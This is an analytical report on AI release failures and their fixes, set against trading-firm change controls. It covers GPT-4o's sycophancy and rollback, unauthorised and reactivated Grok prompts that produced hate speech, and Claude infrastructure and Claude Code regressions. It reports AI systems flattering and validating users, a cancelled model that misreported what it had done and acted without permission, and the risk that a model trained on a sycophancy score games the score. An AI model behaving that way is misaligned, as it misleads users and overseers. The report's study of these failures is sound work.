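| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
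| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse. A sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions, such as one who is angry with a relative and asks whether to cut off contact. OpenAI was also extending its tests for deception and hallucination (stating invented facts), but it used these more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved adversarial testing, known as red teaming, for the most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected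 the April update to be "fairly subtle".

The A/B test had a different weakness. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a test that uses the same kind of ratings. The result is strong evidence that users liked the answers, but not that the answers were good for them. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake in 2022 by checking a basket's value in a field that only repeated the number the trader had typed.

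Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. Users liked the answers of the winner, which staff called HH, best and were more likely to come back to it each day. If flattery raises the score, choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates makes the problem worse, because the winner will tend to be one of the more flattering versions.

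In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but HH would still have won if OpenAI had measured long-term satisfaction by how often people returned.

### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

Some expert testers felt that something was wrong with the update, although its scores were good. OpenAI decided to release it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

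Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the fault. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH "off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

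Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. In that case, people at OpenAI recognised the fault, but the company had no procedure for treating their concern as a reason to stop. Requiring a named manager to accept or reject written objections would at least have forced someone to answer them.

A sycophancy evaluation would have given the testers quantitative evidence for their concerns. OpenAI already had reason to build one, because its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. But none of OpenAI's work on the subject had become part of its release process. Similarly, Knight had a $2 million limit in 2012 but nothing that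 enforced it.

Even with an evaluation, OpenAI would have needed to decide in advance what score would block a release. Without a threshold, a company can discount a poor score because of favorable A/B results as easily as it can discount a tester's opinion.

### A prompt edit and a rollback

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
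| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier model |
| Tuesday, April 29 | The rollback is complete for free users, with paid users to follow |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

The Tuesday entry comes from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Fortune quoted.

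The full release took about a day, but OpenAI needed two more days of user feedback and internal data to recognise the problem. A slower release would have exposed fewer people in that time. Holding the update at 5% of users until Sunday, for example, would have limited it to about 25 million of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users. OpenAI would still have needed to look for the right signal, since its small A/B test had already produced misleading results.

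OpenAI could edit the system prompt quickly because this didn't require changing the model, and the edit reduced much of the harm within hours. But the habits learned in training remained in the weights, and an instruction not to flatter only partly counteracts them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, says that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than post-training does. Prompt edits can also cause new faults, as xAI and Anthropic later found.

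Restoring the earlier weights removed every change the update had made to the model. This rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to switch models on a very large service while people were using it. OpenAI was right to edit the prompt first, because the edit protected users during the slower rollback.

Knight's rollback failed because the old code could not safely handle the new orders. OpenAI's old model could handle the same conversations as before, but it was also sycophantic, though less so than the update it replaced. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors.

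OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had introduced the March version as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and described its coding improvements at greater length. A programmer can often undo one edit to conventional software and keep the others. OpenAI could not similarly remove the flattery from GG and keep the coding gains, because training had mixed both into the same weights. It could restore a whole earlier version or train a new one. It also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, which suggests it knew the rollback was not a complete remedy.

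The restored model remained ChatGPT's default for a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The journalists did not sort the cases by model version, and a collection of cases cannot show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, but they describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, so the few days when HH was available cannot account for all of them.

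### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

The most important promise in OpenAI's account was to treat behaviour issues, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised to improve its evaluations, give spot checks more weight, run an "alpha" test with volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

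OpenAI had a sycophancy evaluation by August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and reported scores on a fixed set of prompts. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

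OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it carries the same risk as the thumbs-up signal, because a model can learn to score well while remaining sycophantic in ways the scoring method misses. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is therefore more persuasive than the fixed test result, though if OpenAI used the same scoring method for both, both could miss the same kinds of sycophancy.

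In October 2025 OpenAI published new evaluations with an ordinary update to GPT-5's default model. In an addendum to the system card, it compared the August 15 version with the October 3 version and added a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI published this comparison even though the product name had not changed, which is a clear improvement on how it handled the April update.

The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch came in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more capable than earlier ones, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI gave up a valuable product because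 of how it behaved, which it had not been willing to do in April 2025.

The cancellation does not fully test the promise, however, because OpenAI had poor test results to support its decision. GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want. In April 2025 the test results were good and only the testers were uneasy. OpenAI has also released a model despite a worse test result. The standard GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of threatening hate speech, and OpenAI released it with a promise to improve.

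OpenAI has only partly kept its promise on announcements. Its note for the April 25 update gave users little warning, saying that "subtle changes" made GPT-4o "more proactive". Later notes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are more specific. One from May 2025 covered a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions on making images, and one from March 2026 announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". Two notes from June 2025 listed limitations, but the notes on changes of tone in February and March 2026 described only improvements. One from May 2026 announced that GPT-5.5 Instant users would lose canvas, a writing and coding feature, but it listed no limitations of the new style. The notes through August 2026 do not mention an alpha test.

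### Two later reversals

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, which mark possibly unacceptable material. As with GPT-4o, a change made for one purpose had affected something else, though this time OpenAI already had an automatic count of what got worse.

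The second reversal took much longer, at 25 days. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake, it also did so at the Extended setting, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI corrected the mistake on February 4 and first mentioned the January change in its release notes that day.

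This fault should have been easy to find. OpenAI could have run the same questions at every setting before and after the change and compared the reasoning times. Flattery is much harder to measure, yet OpenAI caught it sooner, probably because users complained loudly about it, while they may never notice a slightly hastier answer.

### Users who wanted the old model back

Many users were glad when OpenAI rolled back the faulty version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but many were unhappy when it withdrew the model altogether four months later.

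OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that complaints immediately filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum. Some users had lost a model that their work depended on. Others found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours after requests from paying customers.

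The customers had some good reasons. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some needed more time to move their creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. But that warmth was hard to separate from the model's sycophancy. GPT-4o's sycophancy score was nearly three times that of the standard GPT-5 model, and users who have grown used to constant approval may experience its removal as a loss. The protests were also a form of user approval, the kind of evidence that had misled OpenAI in April.

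OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to GPT-4o's admirers. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI used the admirers' feedback to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, but 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had reached in 2025 would be 800,000 people. A few days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own substitutes.

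A developer that finds a fault after four days can restore the previous version before people come to rely on the new one in their work or private lives. After a year, withdrawing the new version can itself do harm, and the users most attached to a flattering model may include those it harms most. This is a strong reason to catch behavioural faults early, but a weaker reason to keep a faulty model available, because a developer can reduce the harm of withdrawal by giving notice and running both versions for a while.

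OpenAI has since done some of this. In May 2026 it gave users 30 days' notice of GPT-4.5's retirement and 90 days' notice of o3's. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can keep using some older models for a limited period. These measures have not ended the protests. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were again mourning a model and calling its replacement inferior. OpenAI had introduced the family's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT only four and a half months earlier.

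## Grok and Claude: faults introduced without changing the model

OpenAI's sycophancy problem came from retraining, but a developer can also make a chatbot worse without changing its weights. Between May 2025 and April 2026, xAI did this by changing the instructions that reached Grok, and Anthropic did it by changing Claude's servers, settings and prompts. The edits were small, and several passed all of the developer's pre-release checks.

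### An unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that replies in public when users of the social network X mention it. On May 14, 2025, Grok began raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an edit that somebody had made to the X version's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The edit told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in the words of the company statement that IT-Online reproduced.

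A prompt edit is a believable cause. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. But a company can do it by putting extra text in front of whatever users write.

xAI was less forthcoming about how the edit got through. It said that somebody had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, but it did not name the person.

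The company had given a similar explanation three months earlier, in February, after Grok briefly followed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, but culture is a weak explanation because a new employee could change the live prompt alone.

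By May, xAI had a review process, but an employee could get around it, so it worked like a soft block on a trading desk. A hard block would have been a release system that rejected any prompt a second person had not approved.

The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had again blamed an unauthorised change. Grok's output had also cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll, and when The Decoder reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. Outsiders could not tell, because there was no published record of what the edit contained.

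xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

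### Old instructions return

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which traces the behavior to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code upstream of Grok's replies on X and mistakenly restored instructions that xAI had retired.

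xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and began to investigate. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled Grok's replies, which puts the stop at about 3 p.m. Even if staff noticed nothing until noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. The results pointed to three lines of instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to echo the hate speech in the threads it joined.

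A reviewer might well have objected to the first of these lines. The other two look harmless, and on most threads they probably were, since a cheerful post about football would get a cheerful reply. The update could therefore have passed a test that used only ordinary posts. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compared the episode with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and reported one expert's view that chatbots with live internet access are riskier. Tests for such chatbots have to include hostile threads.

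The old instructions resemble Power Peg, the retired code that Knight Capital left on its servers. Both companies kept something they no longer used, and an unrelated change reactivated it. Deleting the old material would have prevented both accidents, but checking the new code for errors might not have, because the dangerous part was old.

The comparison is imperfect because Power Peg no longer worked properly, whereas Grok's old instructions were intact and the model followed them. Old prompt text also carries a risk that old code does not, because its effect depends on which model receives it. A line that had little effect on an earlier version of Grok might strongly affect a later one. A team that restores an old prompt therefore has to test it with the current model, even if the prompt caused no trouble before.

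The July fault also exposed a gap in the remedy xAI had announced in May. A prompt published on GitHub shows the text a company intends to use, but on July 7 other text reached the model. xAI could have guarded against both faults by checking the instructions just before they reached the model. Software can compute a fingerprint of the approved prompt, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter. If the program that calls the model recomputes the fingerprint before each reply and stops when it differs from the approved one, it blocks both unapproved edits and retired instructions. The people who edit prompts must not be able to change the approved fingerprint, or one person could change both the prompt and the fingerprint.

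xAI instead removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", which means it reorganised the software's structure. That may have been necessary, but it was a much larger change than the one that had caused the trouble, and it needed at least as much testing.

### Doubts about xAI's account

Gizmodo (2025) quoted Grok posts dated July 6, the day before the update that xAI blamed. One referred to "intentional cultural subversion", and others gave false information about budget cuts and the deadly floods in Texas. These posts show that Grok was already giving bad answers, but they are much milder than praise for Hitler, so the July 7 update could still have caused the worst replies.

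A few days before the outburst, Musk had announced an update that would "significantly" improve Grok, so a deliberate change could have contributed. On July 9 he gave another explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits the instruction to match a user's tone, but it does not explain the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, Grok made without prompting.

Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reported Kim's claim that xAI had repeatedly failed to prioritize safety while developing Grok. These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the retired instructions started the outburst, and nothing else prevented it because xAI's safety work was weak.

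xAI's ablations are the best evidence for its account, because removing a line and watching the behaviour stop is a sound way to establish a cause. But xAI ran them itself, and outsiders would need the full prompt and the same version of the model to repeat them.

Grok could not settle the matter either. When X suspended it again in August 2025 over what X called "inappropriate posts", users asked Grok why and got at least three contradictory answers (Gizmodo, 2025). A model has no reliable access to the history of changes to its own prompt. A change log records such changes, which is one reason EU rules require trading firms to keep one.

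### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

Claude's faults in summer 2025 were one layer further down, in the software that runs the model on its chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

| Fault | Introduced | Models affected | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrongly configured servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 to 18 |
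| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | By September 2 |
| Compiler error in token selection | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From September 4 |

The misrouted requests went to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, a context window of a million tokens. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and the context window is the amount of text it can consider at once. At first the fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

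An average of 0.8% understates what some users experienced, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations of 50 messages each, misrouting 0.8% of all messages would affect 40,000 messages in either row of this table.

| Routing | Conversations affected | Misrouted messages in each |
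|---|---|---|
| Each message routed separately | About 33,000 | One or two |
| Whole conversation stays on one server | 800 | 50 |

With sticky routing, more than 99% of these users notice nothing and the rest find the service persistently bad. The two groups contradict each other online, as Claude's users did. Real routing was less extreme than in the second row, and about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

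The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on September 2 and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

### The compiler error

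The third fault involves how Claude chooses each token. Claude first calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then discards the least likely candidates, typically keeping only enough of the top ones to account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability, and draws one of those at random. Discarding the least likely candidates requires ranking them all, which is awkward because the probabilities are spread over many chips.

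Claude's probabilities use a compact 16-bit format. The compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes converts them to a more precise 32-bit format because the chip handles that faster. Anthropic found that two steps could then use different values for the same probability. For illustration, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4012 and the next step, using the rounded values, looks for a token with at least that probability, it finds none, and the most likely token is dropped.

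In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the token-selection code to fix the cause, and removed the workaround because it seemed no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the fast, approximate method the software used to find the most likely tokens. With some combinations of model and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together), that method returned completely wrong results.

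The bug was very hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway, which was sensible, since waiting for proof would have left users exposed. It then switched to an exact ranking method, which was slightly less efficient.

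A temporary fix can stay in place so long that nobody remembers everything it does. Before removing one, a team can run the software with and without it on a wide range of inputs, including some unrelated to the original bug. InfoQ quoted a comment by Mike Hearn, a programmer, who criticised the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks of a single piece of code). His criticism is persuasive here because the ranking step has a right answer, so a program can compare the approximate result with the exact one at every batch size. Anthropic plans to rely on better evaluations of the whole model, which is a much less direct way to find such a bug.

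### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic tested each change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials by its own engineers, then released it first to a small "canary" group of users or servers. None of these checks revealed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic partly attributed this to the fact that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). For example, a model may write a faulty line of code, correct it two steps later and still pass the test.

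Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Trading firms can diagnose faults more easily because their staff can look up every order.

Software can detect routing errors without anyone reading conversations or judging answers. Each request has a length and each server has an intended purpose, so software can count the short requests that arrive at long-context servers. That count should be close to zero, and it would have jumped on August 5. An evaluation sent through the same route could easily have missed the error, because at the original error rate, a test of 100 requests would have sent fewer than one to the wrong server on average.

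Anthropic also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints surged on August 29, staff did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, because it was routine. A procedure that scrutinises only changes classed as risky would also have let it through. A shared timeline of every change, including routine ones, would have shown that it was made the same day complaints surged.

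Anthropic's public updates changed as it learned more. On September 9, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, described two faults and called both resolved. Three days later Anthropic added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. The postmortem described three faults and dated the completion of the routing fix to September 16 on Anthropic's own platform and September 18 on Amazon's. Customers who trusted the first notice and blamed their own software for any remaining trouble would have wasted their time.

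### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months after the postmortem, Anthropic published another. This time the faults were in Claude Code's settings, memory and prompt, and in two other products that shared them. The models and the API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Checks before release | How the problem emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Internal evaluations, which showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays | Users complained |
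| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff | Users complained, and the investigation took more than a week |
| Limits on the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of internal testing | Staff removed prompt lines one by one and ran broader evaluations |

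The lower default was a deliberate decision that turned out badly. Anthropic had measured the loss of quality, thought the faster responses were worth it and explained the change in a message inside the product. When users objected, it added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change. Most people still kept the default, so choosing a default deserves nearly as much care as making a change nobody can reverse.

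Anthropic meant the idle-session change to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps a recent conversation in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, and the next request then has to process the whole conversation again. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gives the extreme example of a user with 900,000 tokens of conversation, whose next message would use up a significant part of their allowance. Anthropic hoped to shrink such requests by clearing the model's old reasoning.

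The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so if the user sent a message in the middle of a task, Claude lost even its reasoning for that task. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the next request again took more computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast, the opposite of what it had intended.

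Staff missed the bug for two reasons. An unrelated internal experiment on message queues at Anthropic made the bug hard to reproduce. A change in how the tool displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The number of expensive requests per session would have been a better warning than reviews or staff use, because the bug directly increased that number.

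The length limits were an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Anthropic wrote the instruction for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also received it. The limits, combined with other edits to the prompt, made coding worse. Testers can detect such a combined effect by removing one line at a time from the full prompt, but they might miss it if they only add the new line to a bare prompt.

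### Separating faults that overlap

Only two of the three changes were in force together, from March 26 to April 7, and none was in force for several days before April 16. The changes were still hard to separate because they affected different people, whose complaints look like random variation when combined. A programmer who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. A colleague who used the default and often left sessions idle would have noticed a decline on March 4 and a worse one after March 26.

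Averages made this worse. Suppose the memory bug affected 10% of sessions and cut their success rate from 70% to 40%. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%

The average falls by only three points, even though the fault is severe in one group of sessions. An analyst who separated the sessions by idle time would immediately see the 30-point drop in that group. So when a change applies only under certain conditions, the developer should first compare the old and new versions under those conditions.

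Outsiders also tried to measure the decline. InfoQ described an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit before researching the problem. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the method is good because counting how often Claude Code reads before it edits requires no judgement about whether the code is right.

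### How many tests a small decline requires

A small test can easily miss a decline like the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually traced to the length limits. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

Suppose the old prompt solves 70% of coding tasks and the new one 67%. Each version attempts its own random sample of tasks. The tester wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% level), and an 80% chance of detecting the real drop (80% power). The number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

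*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 0.70 and 0.67:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,750

The difference is squared in the bottom of the formula, so halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

| Success rate falls from 70% to | Tasks needed per version |
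|---|---|
| 40% | 40 |
| 60% | 350 |
| 65% | 1,370 |
| 67% | 3,750 |
| 69% | 33,200 |

With 500 tasks per version, the chance of detecting the three-point drop is about 17%, so a result of "no regressions" would be almost no evidence that the prompt was safe. Repeating the test every day for weeks on the same 500 tasks would help less than it seems, because the tasks have to be independent, and the hundredth attempt at a task adds little information to the first ten.

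Developers can reduce the number by giving both versions the same tasks. Most tasks are then uninformative, because both versions solve them or both fail. Suppose only the old version solves 5% of tasks and only the new version solves 2%. The versions disagree on 7% of tasks, and the number needed falls to

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 0.07 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 610

Real savings are usually smaller. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even two copies of the same version disagree on some tasks. If the disagreement rises to 20%, the test needs about 1,740 tasks.

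Running more evaluations makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent evaluations at the 5% significance level on a harmless change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Anthropic saw its 3% drop on one evaluation, so it could have been due to chance, although that is less likely because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both showed the same drop. Reverting the prompt was still right, because a mistaken reversal would only have made some answers wordier.

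### The remedies and their gaps

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. The live evaluations address the routing fault in particular, since a test sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot find it. For the same reason, British regulators had wanted Citigroup to send test trades through its whole chain of systems.

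Anthropic's April 2026 promises were closer to trading firms' change control. The company will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and has told staff to restrict a change meant for one model to that model. More employees will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a broader evaluation, a gradual rollout and a soak period, during which the company watches the change before releasing it more widely.

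These measures would probably have caught the length limits, if the broader evaluations were large enough. They are less certain to catch another memory bug. Anthropic's staff missed the earlier one partly because an unrelated display change hid it even in the public version. The bug also came from an efficiency improvement, which an engineer might not have classed as a possible threat to the model's intelligence, and then the soak period would not have applied. Trading firms also wrongly class some changes as minor. Rolling out every change gradually would remove the need to judge which ones are risky.

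A soak period has to be long enough for the fault to appear. Ten minutes is enough to catch a crash, but catching a bug that starts after an idle hour takes at least a day of ordinary use. Gradual rollouts supply far more data than any evaluation, since 1% of a popular service may be thousands of sessions a day. But live sessions have no correct answers to check against, so the developer has to count signs of trouble, such as abandoned tasks, repeated requests and edits that users undo.

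Critics thought Anthropic had been slow to explain itself. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information during an incident, not a detailed account weeks later. This criticism is fair for two of the three changes, but Anthropic did announce the change to the effort setting at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

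One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. The objection is sound because a benchmark score applies only to the combination of model, prompt and settings tested. A user also reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the reversal. This user cited the phrase "short and concise", which differs from the wording of the 25- and 100-word limits, so Anthropic may have removed those limits and left more general advice in place.

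### Failures that a status page can miss

Anthropic finds complete failures much faster than poor answers. At 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company posted its first notice six minutes later. On November 27, it deployed a fix for errors in Claude Fable 5.2 six minutes after its first notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Software can count failed requests because each one produces an error code, but it records a forgetful or badly reasoned answer as a success.

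Grok had a fault of this kind in August 2026. Users of Grok Lite, a web version, asked ordinary questions and received strings of unrelated words. One user who wanted a PDF got several paragraphs that began "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). xAI called it "a rare temporary generation glitch", advised users to start a new chat and referred them to a status page that listed no incidents. Some still got gibberish after refreshing the page. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records that xAI has resolved the fault.

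xAI's explanation did not identify a change, so the cause could have been a new release, a failing server or something else. Whatever it was, software could have detected it without understanding the users' questions. A small language model can score how probable each reply is as ordinary English, and a run of unrelated words would score far below normal. An alert on that score could have put the incident on the status page before users reported it on Reddit.

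## Fine-tuned models and the rule that brokers answer for their clients

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic themselves made the changes that went wrong in GPT-4o, Grok and Claude, but customers can change a model too. A company can order a fine-tune, which is a version of the developer's model trained further on the company's own examples. The company can then offer the fine-tune to the public while it runs on the developer's servers. If the fine-tune goes wrong, the cause may be the customer's examples, the original model or the interaction between them. Trading regulators faced a similar problem, because many firms trade on an exchange through a broker, using software the broker did not write.

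### What a broker must do about its clients' orders

Suppose a fund in Dubai has direct electronic access to an exchange in Paris through a French broker. A chapter of RTS 6, *Direct Electronic Access*, sets out the broker's duties.

Before connecting the fund, the broker must examine its ownership, strategies, systems, controls, finances and trading history, and find out who at the fund deals with errors. The broker must reassess the fund's systems and controls every year, taking account of changes in the fund's staff, ownership or scale of trading.

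The broker must also apply its own pre-trade controls to every order, separately from the fund's, and only the broker may change the limits in its own controls. If the fund caps its orders at €50 million and the broker caps them at €10 million, the broker's system rejects an order for €12 million. The broker may use controls from an outside supplier or the exchange, but it stays responsible for whether they work. It must be able to stop the fund's orders, suspend the fund's access and review the fund's internal controls.

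According to ESMA, a client and its broker share responsibility for compliance if the client is itself an authorised EU investment firm. The Dubai fund is not one, so its broker alone is responsible. American rules are similar. FINRA's *Market Access* explains that they effectively prohibit "naked" access, in which a client's orders reach the exchange without passing the broker's checks.

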